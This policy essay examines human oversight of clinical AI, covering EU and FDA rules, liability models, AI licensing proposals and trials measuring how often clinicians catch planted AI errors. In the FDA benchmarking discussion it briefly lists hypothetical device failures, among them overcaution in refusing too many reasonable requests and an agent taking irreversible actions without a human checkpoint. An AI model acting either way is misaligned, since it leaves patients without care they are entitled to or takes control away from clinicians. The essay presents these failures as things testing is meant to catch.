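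None of these requirements applies to medical devices yet. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed the high-risk requirements for medical devices by a year, to 2 August 2028. The requirements for stand-alone high-risk systems start on 2 December 2027. The European Parliament says the delay is meant to give time for the necessary standards and support measures.

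Even after August 2028, the requirements will cover a device already on the market only if its design changes significantly. A scan-reading program that goes on sale in 2027 and stays the same could therefore remain outside Article 14. High-risk systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030.

The requirements could also change before they apply. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where it will limit the Act's requirements, including Article 14, because medical device law already gives equal or better protection. These limits must not reduce overall protection. In December 2025, the Commission proposed a separate reform that would make device law the main framework and apply the AI Act to devices only to a limited extent. The European Parliament's public health committee has largely kept that proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's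 public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*.

### Blame without control

A common objection to requiring a clinician's approval is that it can make clinicians responsible for outputs they can't check. Suppose a hospital requires its psychiatrists to use a suicide-risk score but can't tell them how the model produces it. If a patient dies, the family's lawyer may ask why the psychiatrist overrode a high score from a validated tool, or why they trusted a low one. Madeira and colleagues worry that psychiatrists will end up "formally responsible while becoming practically deferential".

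Fear of blame may also affect care before anyone sues. Madeira and colleagues cite a survey of 254 Italian psychiatrists, most of whom reported practising defensively under perceived legal pressure. Italian courts may hold psychiatrists responsible for some consequences of a patient's behaviour, so the pressure may be lower elsewhere. The survey was about professional liability in general and didn't measure how psychiatrists respond to AI. But it suggests that a psychiatrist might follow an AI tool's score because doing so is easier to defend, even if they doubt it is right for the patient.

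In October 2026, groups representing health care providers asked the FDA to make developers responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices. They argued that the companies making these tools are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). Developers could bear this responsibility while clinicians still make the final decision.

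The providers' argument seems right about faults in the model, because a developer can inspect the training data and run the program on thousands of test cases, which a doctor can't do. But the developer usually can't know that a patient seemed confused during the appointment. According to Ortho Spine News, the AMA says physicians are uniquely qualified to judge whether an AI tool is valid for a given indication. That is compatible with the providers' argument if developers measure how often the tool is wrong and physicians judge whether that performance is good enough for a particular use.

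One idea in the FDA's discussion paper is to ask whether a device performs at least as well as a reference clinician on the same task. DHInsights notes that it is unclear how this comparison would fit with legal accountability and liability for harm. A device could make fewer mistakes than the average doctor and still injure someone, and that patient would need to know who was liable.

### Sharing accountability without removing the clinician

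Madeira and colleagues compare four ways to assign liability. Suppose that the suicide-risk score is wrongly low, the psychiatrist discharges the patient, and the patient dies.

| Model | Who would be liable | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance | The psychiatrist has some protection if relying on a validated tool was reasonable | Encourages clinicians to accept outputs too easily |
| Deviance | The psychiatrist is fully liable, because the score is only a tool | Lets developers and hospitals pass on risks that they control |
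| No-fault | Insurance or a common fund pays the family without proof of individual fault | May give everyone too little reason to prevent harm |
| Layered | The developer, hospital and psychiatrist are each liable for what they controlled and could have prevented | Families and courts may have to work out which failure caused the harm |

They prefer the layered model, in which developers would be responsible for poor design, inadequate testing and misleading claims. Hospitals would be responsible for choosing the tool, testing it locally, training staff, monitoring performance and arranging escalation. Clinicians would be responsible for how they applied the output to a particular patient. If a hospital imposed an opaque score without testing it on its own patients, the main failure would probably not be the psychiatrist's. If the tool was transparent, well tested and used as intended, the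 psychiatrist would remain responsible for interpreting its output.

EU law supports only part of this model. The revised Product Liability Directive makes producers liable for defective software even if they weren't negligent, and it covers medically recognised psychological harm. A court can sometimes presume that a product was defective if its technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. But a hospital can also cause harm by using a sound product badly, for example by failing to train its staff. Such claims depend on each country's negligence law, because the Commission listed a proposed directive on AI liability for withdrawal in 2025. Madeira and colleagues present the layered model as a proposal.

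The layered model addresses the complaint that clinicians take all the blame, while leaving them the final decision. But it weakens the accountability argument for giving them that decision, because patients would have a clearer claim against developers and hospitals.

Sharing the blame also doesn't help a clinician recognise a wrong output. Madeira and colleagues propose a standard for this, called "human-in-reasoning". The clinician would need to understand what the tool is for and where it fails, check its output against the patient's situation, and record why they followed or overrode it. Madeira and colleagues acknowledge that this takes protected time and could turn into paperwork. A written reason is weak evidence of careful thought, because a rushed doctor can accept the output and write the justification afterwards.

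### The claim that clinicians catch enough errors

The case for having a clinician decide rests partly on the empirical claim that clinicians notice errors often enough. A clinician's knowledge of the patient protects the patient only if the clinician uses it to stop wrong outputs without overriding too many correct ones. Madeira and colleagues acknowledge that there is little direct evidence from psychiatry. Studies of automation bias in other settings suggest that people rely too much on systems that seem advanced, have their institution's backing or are used under time pressure, and all three conditions are common in hospitals. There is a strong case for requiring a clinician's decision when the consequences are serious if clinicians with realistic workloads still catch most dangerous errors, but if they catch few, only the arguments about duty and accountability remain.

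## The view that proven systems should be allowed to act alone within set limits

If clinicians miss most dangerous errors, having them approve each case takes their time and gives patients little protection. That is one reason to let a proven system act alone within set limits, such as a list of drugs, a range of doses or a type of patient. The system would escalate any case outside those limits, and oversight of the system as a whole would replace clinicians' approval of each case.

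Developers can also build limits into the software. Innolitics describes UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025, as a conversational program wrapped around a fixed protocol. The language model talks to the patient but doesn't create the treatment rules. A clinician still supervises UpDoc, so it doesn't act alone.

### Patients with no clinician to wait for

Nearly half of US adults, about 120 million people, have high blood pressure. Only about one in four of them has it under control, although the drugs work well and are usually cheap. The Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI), a non-profit that evaluates health technology, gives these figures in a February 2026 report on a workshop about autonomous care. Treatment requires repeated measurements and dose changes, which PHTI argues current services can't provide for everyone who needs them.

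As a rough estimate, if each of the 90 million people with uncontrolled blood pressure needed four dose decisions a year, and a physician spent two minutes approving each one, the approvals would take 12 million hours a year. That is the full-time work of about 6,700 physicians, at 1,800 hours each. At ten minutes per decision, it would take more than 33,000 physicians. There might be enough physicians for quick approvals, but those are the least likely to catch an error.

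Alon Bergman, a senior fellow at Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that helping clinicians see more patients can't close a shortfall of tens of thousands of physicians. In Bergman's view, only systems that handle a defined part of care with little or no supervision would expand capacity. That claim seems too strong, since a tool that halves the time each patient takes also adds capacity, though clinicians' hours still limit that gain.

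Participants in PHTI's workshop felt strongly that regulators should compare AI with the care patients actually get. They pointed out that only about half of patients receive the care that guidelines recommend, though this figure comes from a 2003 study. Some patients get no treatment at all, so a tool that performs worse than a good doctor could still help them. The argument is much weaker where patients can already see a doctor. If a city hospital used the same tool to replace its doctors, the fair comparison would be with those doctors.

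### Four levels of autonomy in prescribing

PHTI divides AI prescribing for high blood pressure into four levels:

| Level | What the system does | What the clinician does |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Assistive | Displays blood pressure trends | Decides whether to change the medicine |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Recommends a change, or escalates readings that are out of range | Approves each change |
| 3. Supervised autonomy | Tells the patient to change the dose, following an approved algorithm | Steps in only if the patient crosses a safety threshold |
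| 4. Full autonomy | Starts and adjusts prescriptions | Nothing |

Most products on the market are at level 1 or 2. PHTI says AI will deliver its full value only at levels 3 and 4, where the number of clinicians no longer limits the number of dose changes.

The evidence PHTI cites for those levels is thin. The randomised trials it cites found modest reductions in blood pressure, but they tested level 1 and 2 tools, so they can't show what would happen if nobody approved the changes. For level 3, PHTI cites a pilot of autonomous lifestyle coaching that had no control group, and bad advice about exercise is usually less dangerous than a wrong dose of medication. PHTI calls level 4 hypothetical. Doctronic's program is hard to assign to a level because it can renew a prescription without prior approval but can't start one.

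A 2023 randomised trial supports this view more directly. *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (Medical Economics, 2026) reports that patients with type 2 diabetes who used a voice-based AI to adjust their insulin reached their best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. The faster result matters because months of poor blood sugar control also harm patients. However, it does not show how often such a system would recommend a dangerous dose.

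*Artificial Intelligence Should Not Prescribe Alone*, a pharmacy editorial, concludes that the evidence may support supervised use in selected workflows but doesn't justify autonomous prescribing. PHTI proposes extending autonomy gradually, the way hospitals give trainee doctors more independence as they show competence. That is a reasonable way to collect the missing evidence, provided the early stages include enough patients to reveal rare errors.

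### When a reviewer makes care worse

The argument from scarcity is that autonomous AI can substitute for care that patients can't get. Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues (2026) go further in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, arguing that AI alone will probably provide better care than physicians, whether or not they use AI, in tasks such as taking a history, diagnosing, choosing tests and managing chronic disease. They expect autonomous systems to be ready for some real clinical workflows by 2030.

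Supporters argue that AI already outperforms doctors in many comparisons. Medical Economics reports that OpenAI's 2025 model o3 put the correct final diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while twenty internal medicine physicians did so in 15.9% of a 302-case subset. Supporters also point to how humans and AI perform together. A 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments found that combining the two improved results when the humans were better to begin with, but worsened them when the AI was better.

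Reviewers wrongly overriding the system would explain this, because a better system leaves them fewer errors to catch. Emanuel and colleagues also cite research showing that people often override an algorithm even after learning that it is more accurate than they are, and that highly trained experts do this most. Doctors may also lose skill as they rely on AI, which would make them worse reviewers.

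Most of this evidence comes from simulated cases, as Emanuel and colleagues acknowledge. Average accuracy can also obscure the most serious errors. A physician who introduces errors into ten low-stakes recommendations and stops one fatal one lowers the system's accuracy but may make patients safer. Two of the essay's four authors have financial interests in the outcome. Neal Khosla runs the AI health company Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai and OpenAI.

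In *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Axios, 2026), John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, said that "physicians have to be in the loop" and asked whether anyone with chest pain would want an AI model to treat them in an emergency room. This is a fair challenge to the broad prediction, but a weaker one to a system that only adjusts blood pressure tablets and sends anyone with chest pain to a doctor.

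Another argument for autonomy is speed. In an example from RAPS's textbook chapter *Artificial Intelligence*, a surgeon may not sense an eye-surgery robot's position well enough, or decide quickly enough, to correct it in real time. The chapter suggests that continuous oversight and later reviews of results may be safer than direct control. This argument applies only to actions where seconds or fine precision matter.

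This view also gives less weight to explainability, because it relies on a record of good results. Nord-Bronzyk, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Policymakers Toward Better AI Ethics Integration in Healthcare Regulation*, point out that doctors prescribe medicines such as aspirin without fully understanding why they work. They suggest judging an unexplainable tool by whether using it leads to good outcomes. But they add that explanations also help with audits, error analysis and legal accountability. Those uses become more important when no clinician reviews the case before the tool acts.

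### Licensing AI like doctors

Under this view, someone has to decide when a system is proven. The FDA has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools, mostly for narrow tasks that it can test one at a time. But a generative model may interpret a blood test, suggest a dose and counsel the patient in one conversation. *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar and colleagues, 2025) therefore explores licensing such systems much as states license clinicians.

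Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel (2026), in *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI*, develop the idea for systems that make decisions without case-by-case review. Bergman explained to Penn LDI how it would work for an AI providing primary care in a rural clinic that has lost its physicians:

1. The system takes all three steps of the US medical licensing examination and any relevant specialty exams. It must score at or above the median of recent human candidates.
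2. It works under supervision in the clinic, where clinicians review its cases until it has performed adequately on a set number of patients.
3. It receives a licence for defined tasks in that setting. It might take histories and recommend next steps, for example, but not prescribe without a clinician.
4. It must renew the licence every year or two, with monitoring in between.

Limiting the licence to one setting partly addresses the worry that a tool approved for places without doctors will spread to places that have them. The licensing proposal also doesn't depend on AI being better than a physician who uses AI. Wachter and Emanuel wrote it together, although Wachter has called AI-only care medicine's "economy class" and Emanuel expects it to become the best care available.

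Bakul Patel, who works on digital health regulation at Google, and David Blumenthal of Harvard propose a similar sequence of certification exams, supervision by expert clinicians, and periodic retraining and recertification. The FDA could run this process, or a new public-private board could grant and withdraw certification, according to Craven's *Experts propose new framework for overseeing genAI health tools* (2026). The FDA also lists public reporting among the features of such proposals. Public reporting could let a hospital check a system's record before using it.

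Oscar Freyer and colleagues in Dresden consider clinician-style qualification for AI a long-term option. They think regulators could more realistically create voluntary alternative routes to market, with continuing oversight based on real-world performance, according to EKFZ for Digital Health's *Autonomous AI Agents in Healthcare*. A regulator could move a product back to the ordinary route if its maker broke the rules.

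### The FDA's version

The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper adapts these ideas to medical devices. It says a generative device may have too many possible inputs and outputs for the agency to test a representative sample, as Eglovitch (2026) reports in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*. The agency would instead assess the competence of the finished product, not just the underlying model. The same model can behave differently when another company adds its own instructions, databases and safety filters.

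The assessment would begin with benchmarking, which means running many standard tests without involving patients. Innolitics lists ten elements in four groups, and the failures below illustrate what each group of tests could reveal.

| Group | What the tests would cover | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising and escalating emergencies, staying within scope, and expressing uncertainty | Reassuring a user whose symptoms are getting worse |
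| Clinical proficiency | Medical knowledge, gathering information, calculation, and communication | Ignoring poor kidney function when calculating a dose |
| Generalizability | Consistency across repeated runs and different wording, and performance across groups of patients | Giving different advice when the same symptoms come in a different order |
| Agentic conduct | Planning within safe limits, noticing errors in other software, and pausing for human approval | Taking an irreversible action without a human checkpoint |

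A device could also fail by refusing too many reasonable requests. Because human checkpoints are required, even a competent agent might need case-by-case review for its most dangerous actions.

Clinical confirmation would follow, using one or more of five methods. In rising order of rigour and patient exposure, they are:

1. **Retrospective evaluation:** the developer runs the device on stored information from real patients.
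2. **Shadow deployment:** the device runs alongside normal care, but clinicians and patients don't see its outputs.
3. **Standardised patients:** trained actors consult the device.
4. **Clinician adjudication:** clinicians judge how the device handled real cases.
5. **A prospective study:** researchers follow patients as they use the device, sometimes in a randomised trial.

Not every device would need a prospective study. The FDA would require judges, including any AI model used as a judge, to be independent of both the device maker and the model developer.

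For many devices, the standard could be a panel of qualified clinicians or "a median clinician in practice", according to Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors*. The same device could meet one standard and fail the other. If a panel caught a drug interaction that the median clinician missed, a device that also missed it would fail only against the panel. PHTI's comparison with the care patients actually get could be even more lenient.

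### What examinations leave out

An exam question usually gives the relevant facts in medical language. Someone having a heart attack might ask which antacid works fastest and never mention the pain in their arm. A system could answer the exam question perfectly and still fail to ask this person any follow-up questions. Public test questions may also have been in the system's training data, which would inflate its score.

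The FDA's reply is to combine benchmarks with clinical confirmation. Lenz notes that benchmarks may not reveal problems with user interaction, workflow or the patient population. Lenz considers the five methods reasonable because they are already used for other kinds of devices.

Most of the methods leave part of the problem untested. A stored record contains only the answers to questions asked at the time, so it can't show how the patient would have answered a new one. Actors can answer new questions, but they know which illness they are portraying and aren't frightened or in pain. A prospective study with real users avoids both problems. There is a strong case for always requiring one for a safety-critical tool that talks directly to patients.

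### How many cases are enough

A system can perform flawlessly in a study and still make serious errors too rarely for the study to detect. If the true rate of serious errors is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing none in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest error rate compatible with a perfect record at 95% confidence, which is roughly 3/*n*.

| Cases with no serious errors | Highest true rate still plausible |
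|---:|---:|
| 250 | about 1 in 84 |
| 1,250 | about 1 in 420 |
| 3,000 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | about 1 in 10,000 |

The first two rows match the 250 patients in Doctronic's first review stage and the 1,250 in its first two stages combined, counting one renewal per patient. Even if a system made no serious errors in 3,000 cases, its true rate could still be 1,000 serious errors in a million. The rate could also be far lower, or zero, but 3,000 cases would be too few to show that.

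These figures are also optimistic because they assume that the judges recognise every serious error. If the judges recognise only 70%, finding no serious errors in 3,000 cases is compatible with a true rate of about 1 in 700. One observed error raises the number of cases needed to rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000 from about 3,000 to about 4,750. If only 150 of the 3,000 patients are on dialysis, finding no serious errors among them is compatible with a rate of 2% in dialysis patients.

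That last problem affects PHTI's recommendation to start with lower-risk patients and expand quickly to higher-risk ones. Thousands of successful dose changes in otherwise healthy people are little evidence of how the system would perform in patients with failing kidneys, so the developer would need to start counting again for the new group.

Showing that a system is safer than doctors takes even more cases. If doctors made serious errors in 1 in 1,000 cases and the system in 1 in 2,000, a trial would need about 47,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

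Medical boards don't ask new doctors for 3,000 flawless cases, as a supporter of licensing could point out, but a fault in a program can affect everyone who uses it, while a doctor's blind spot affects only that doctor's patients. A stronger argument for licensing is that software can build up cases faster than any doctor. Retrospective evaluation and shadow deployment could supply 30,000 cases without putting patients at risk, although judging them at ten minutes each would take 5,000 hours.

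The number required should also depend on how serious a failure would be. A possible error rate of 1 in 1,000 may be acceptable for vitamin E but not for apixaban. The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz writes that the agency has suggested this trade before but has been reluctant to make it in practice.

### Who would grant the licence

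In the United States, states license doctors and the FDA regulates devices, so a device that does a doctor's work doesn't fit clearly under either system. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts worry about the FDA's authority over such devices and about confusion between regulators. Lenz thinks that the FDA's ideas for testing devices before release fit its existing processes, but that its ideas for monitoring them afterwards may need new powers. The objection about authority is therefore weaker against benchmarking than against a renewable licence.

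Bergman wants Congress to create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight, which would charge developers fees and issue certifications that bind the states. Others would give this role to the states. ALEC's *Clinical AI Services Act*, a model bill from an organisation that drafts legislation for state lawmakers, treats autonomous clinical AI as a professional service rather than a federally regulated device. A version in the Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) sorts licences by the system's role and the patient's condition, and says that states must not use regulation to protect the incomes of human clinicians. Bergman advises states against certifying clinical competence. Differing state standards could also let a developer start in whichever state required the least evidence.

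Any licensing body would also have to decide who holds the licence. One company may build the underlying model, another may adapt it for medicine, and a hospital may connect it to patient records. *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, an editorial by Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025), calls the licensing proposal "a clever thought experiment" and identifies defining the responsible party and finding enough regulatory expertise as challenges. The licence would also need to specify which model updates require a new test, because a doctor rarely changes suddenly but a developer can replace a model halfway through a two-year licence.

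Withdrawing a program's licence could be harder than granting it. When a board suspends a doctor, other doctors can often take on the patients. If a regulator suspended a program that had become the only source of care for thousands of people, they would all lose that care on the same day. The shortage of clinicians that justified letting the program act alone would also make it harder to suspend.

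## Do clinicians catch the system's mistakes?

Because nobody in ordinary care knows which of a system's outputs were wrong, researchers measure catch rates by planting wrong advice in experiments.

### Experiments with planted errors

In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions from what the radiologists believed was a new AI product. The researchers had made up the suggestions. Each one was a BI-RADS category, the standard rating of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first 10 were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, gives the results:

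| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. When the suggestion was right, radiologists chose a different category about one time in five (middle column), though some of that is probably ordinary disagreement over neighbouring categories.

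*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half received the model's normal recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Physicians given the normal recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those given the flawed ones scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. The group given flawed recommendations also put the right diagnosis first less often, by 18.3 percentage points after adjustment.

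All of these physicians had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Only about 70% of them consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so some of the wrong advice went unread. If the scores average all six cases, the loss on the three with deliberate errors was larger than 14 points. But the trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether physicians given wrong advice did worse than they would have alone. In an earlier simulation, 223 health professionals were less accurate with wrong AI advice than without AI, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*.

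Biro and colleagues (2025) tested a task closer to routine sign-off. They gave 20 primary care physicians 18 messages from fictitious patients, each with an AI-drafted reply, and planted errors in four of the drafts. On average, the physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one corrected all four, according to PcMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, epocrates reports. Yet 90% of the physicians called the drafts trustworthy.

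### Better results in other settings

Some reviewers do much better. In a crossover trial of AI-assisted lung pathology, the AI's displayed prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 cases, or about 2.3%. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports only 12 observations in which a pathologist lost accuracy by adopting the AI's mistake. If all 12 came from those 120 cases, the AI misled a pathologist in a tenth of them. The pathologists didn't necessarily catch the other nine-tenths, because a pathologist who would have made the same mistake without the AI doesn't count as having lost accuracy.

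Human review also cut clinically significant errors in speech recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, according to *For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinical documentation. Speech recognition mistakes often produce nonsensical phrases, which are easier to notice than fluent but false sentences.

Evidence from real care is harder to interpret. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) examined real replies to patients and found that the drafts clinicians chose to use had 60% fewer errors (0.27 per draft, against 0.69). So clinicians seem to reject many bad drafts. But subtle errors of clinical reasoning, which may be the most dangerous kind, made up a larger share of the remaining errors. These included failures to escalate a case or to tell the patient when to seek help.

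Another real-world trial, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, looked for signs that physicians were copying the assessments of a chatbot used in specialist referrals. A classifier did barely better than chance at identifying which clinical notes came from chatbot-assisted consultations. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but it doesn't show how those physicians would have handled a wrong assessment.

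### The clinician, the AI and the pair

Gaube and colleagues describe three increasingly demanding ways for oversight to work. A person can take over when the system fails, detect its errors, or intervene so well that the person and the system together outperform either alone. Trials that compare a clinician alone, an AI alone and the two together test the third.

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly assigned 50 physicians to use conventional resources with or without GPT-4. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* gives median scores of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, which wasn't a statistically significant difference. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians with only conventional resources, so physicians using GPT-4 did much worse than GPT-4 did by itself.

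The physicians may have used the model badly. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, repeated the test on the same cases with 70 clinicians and a version of GPT-4 customised to compare its reasoning with the clinician's. Clinicians scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% if they answered before seeing the AI's opinion, and 85% if they saw the AI's opinion first. The AI alone scored 87%, which wasn't significantly better than clinicians using it. Only 8% of these clinicians had never used generative AI, compared with 32% of those in the 2024 trial, so experience may explain part of the improvement.

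*AI Consilium* (2026) describes a later trial of GPT-4 on treatment decisions that found a similar pattern. Physicians with the model scored higher but took longer than those without it, and they didn't reliably beat the model alone. The paper also cites a meta-analysis in which clinicians with a language model outperformed those without one on average, though publication bias may have inflated the benefit.

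These averages don't separate the errors that clinicians caught from the ones they introduced. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, published enough detail to do so. Their 46 physicians answered multiple-choice questions in dermatology, then saw the answer and sources of an AI assistant called CORA, and could change their minds. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The counts for the 736 decisions also imply that CORA was right 87.5% of the time, and they break down as follows:

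| | Physician's final answer right | Physician's final answer wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| CORA right (644 decisions) | 577 | 67 |
| CORA wrong (92 decisions) | 31 | 61 |

The physicians stopped 31 of CORA's 92 errors (34%) but also rejected 67 of its 644 correct answers (about 10%). Letting them decide therefore reduced the total number of correct answers.

In the 48 decisions where the physician's first answer was right, physicians resisted wrong advice 64.6% of the time. Chanda and colleagues emphasise this more favourable figure, but it excludes the other 44 decisions, in which the physician and CORA both started out wrong and no physician went on to find the right answer. A reviewer who doesn't already know the answer seems to have little chance of catching the error.

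### Do newer models change the result?

CORA ran on Llama 4 Scout, an open-weight model that was not the strongest available. It correctly answered 93% of the questions on a larger dermatology benchmark when it ran on GPT-5. The other comparisons used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are older than both.

Newer models have widened the lead over clinicians working alone. In *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, raters gave clinicians 2.86 out of 5 for following guidelines on primary care cases written in Kenya, while language models including OpenAI's o3 received 4.25 to 4.72. The clinicians also scored lower on avoiding possible harm. *No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts* cites Brodeur and colleagues, who found that a reasoning model outperformed physicians on several benchmarks,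 some using real emergency department cases.

Neither comparison tested a clinician and a newer model together. A reviewer can improve less on a more accurate model, as the break-even rate implies. But greater model accuracy does little to weaken the results of the planted-error trials, because the researchers wrote those errors themselves. The errors that a newer model still makes may also be harder to recognise than GPT-4's.

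### Catch rates and false override rates

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) collects several more catch rates from clinical notes. The table lists them beside the rates from the experiments above.

| Reviewers and task | Wrong outputs caught | Correct outputs overridden |
|---|---:|---:|
| Radiologists rating mammograms | 20–46%, rising with experience | 18–20% |
| Primary care physicians checking replies to patients | 33% | Not reported |
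| Physicians answering dermatology questions | 34% | 10% |
| Physicians checking notes with planted errors | about 25–33% | Not reported |
| Clinicians looking for omissions, with the source document beside the note | 50% | Not reported |
| Twelve radiologists looking for missing words | 62% on average (42–92%) | Not reported |

A reasonable starting assumption is therefore that clinicians catch about a third of the errors they can find only by thinking about the case. The rate can be much higher for errors visible on the page. The range among the twelve radiologists also suggests that the choice of reviewer can matter as much as having a reviewer at all.

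The number of errors clinicians miss also depends on how many the system makes. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) audited 565 notes from three commercial AI scribes, which draft a clinical note from a recorded consultation. They verified errors in 24.8% of the notes, not counting invented identities and dates that a patient's record would have supplied. If each faulty note had one error and clinicians caught a third of these errors before signing, about one note in six would still enter the record with a mistake.

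False override rates are less certain because few studies report them. Taken at face value, the reported rates imply that case-by-case review of an accurate system does more harm than good. If the system errs in 2% of cases, clinicians catch 34% of those errors, and a false override does as much harm as a missed error, then review breaks even at a false override rate of only about 0.7%. The measured rates are 10% and above, but they come from tasks in which clinicians had to give their own answer. A physician who only approves or rejects a prescription renewal probably overrides far less often, and probably catches fewer errors too.

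### Why errors get through

Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review of aviation, medicine and the military explained both automation bias and complacency, the tendency to rely on automated advice, as problems of attention. As *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises their account, people have limited attention and move it away from whatever a machine seems to be handling well. If they are right, a clinician can miss an error without being lazy or ignorant, and telling clinicians to be careful may achieve little.

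People also defer to an output more when checking it takes more effort. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong outputs more often. A hospital that uses AI to cover for missing specialists may therefore rely on the reviewers least able to check it.

Giving reviewers more time might make the errors they adopt from an AI smaller without making them rarer, judging by the pathology experiment in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026). Experts estimated whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a sample, then saw an AI's estimate. In 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%), they abandoned a correct judgement for the AI's wrong one. They did this about as often with a time limit as without one, but their estimates were further from the truth under the limit.

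Clinicians may be less likely to catch errors when errors are rare. In the planted-error experiments, the advice was wrong in 22% to 50% of cases, often enough for an alert participant to become suspicious. A physician who has approved 400 correct renewals in a row has much less reason to expect the next one to be wrong, so real catch rates could be lower than the experimental ones. The lung pathologists did well with an AI that was rarely wrong, but they had to examine each slide to make their own diagnosis, a step that someone who only signs off a finished output can skip.

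The interface can make it easy for clinicians to skip checking the system's output. Sending a drafted reply unchanged takes less work than rewriting it, which may be why so many faulty drafts went out unedited. Disagreeing with the system can also create problems for the clinician. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes an endocrinologist who judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as probably cancerous. Accepting the flag may lead to an unnecessary biopsy, but a doctor who overrides it must document the decision, reassure the patient and risk being liable for a delayed cancer diagnosis.

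### Loss of skill

Reviewers may also get worse over time. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied four Polish centres that had started using AI to help find polyps. It compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those performed without AI in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of the 795 procedures before and 22.4% of the 648 after.

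If AI caused the fall, experienced doctors lost some ability within months. But the study was observational, so the second group of patients may have had fewer adenomas, or doctors may have been busier in those months. Centres may also have used AI more for some kinds of patients than others, which would change the mix of patients examined without it. And the study measured how well doctors find adenomas unaided, not whether they notice when an AI misses one.

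The result still matters for any plan that relies on clinicians as a backup. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* lists the ability to proceed safely when the system is unavailable as one of the conditions for meaningful oversight. A hospital could test this ability by having clinicians work some sessions without AI and tracking their results.

### What a reviewer needs

Toro-Tobon argues in the *BMJ* that "clinician in the loop" is a flawed solution. The FDA, the EU and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs, but Toro-Tobon calls it a "fragile assumption" that clinicians can care for patients and also reliably detect errors in complex systems. This approach shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors who are already short of time and attention. The experiments mostly support this argument. Review may still be useful,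 since stopping a third of fatal errors would matter a great deal, but a hospital can't treat a clinician's signature as proof that an output is safe.

In *Who's really in the loop?*, published in the *Lancet*, Abulibdeh (2026) goes further and calls such oversight more "symbolic reassurance than substantive protection". The argument is partly about fairness, since a single reviewer, however much time they have, may not notice harm to people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once.

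Van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen want to keep clinicians' judgement but make it effective. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* sets out their four conditions:

- **Knowledge:** the clinician understands the system.
- **Time:** the clinician has long enough to assess its outputs.
- **Authority:** the clinician may challenge its recommendations.
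- **Practical ability to intervene:** the clinician can act on a disagreement in time to change what happens.

They want hospitals to build in these conditions from procurement through the system's retirement, so that safety doesn't depend on individual vigilance. A hospital can check most of them before a tool goes live. If a radiologist has 30 seconds per scan, or a pharmacy dispenses a drug before the physician sees the renewal, the review fails a condition however good the clinician is.

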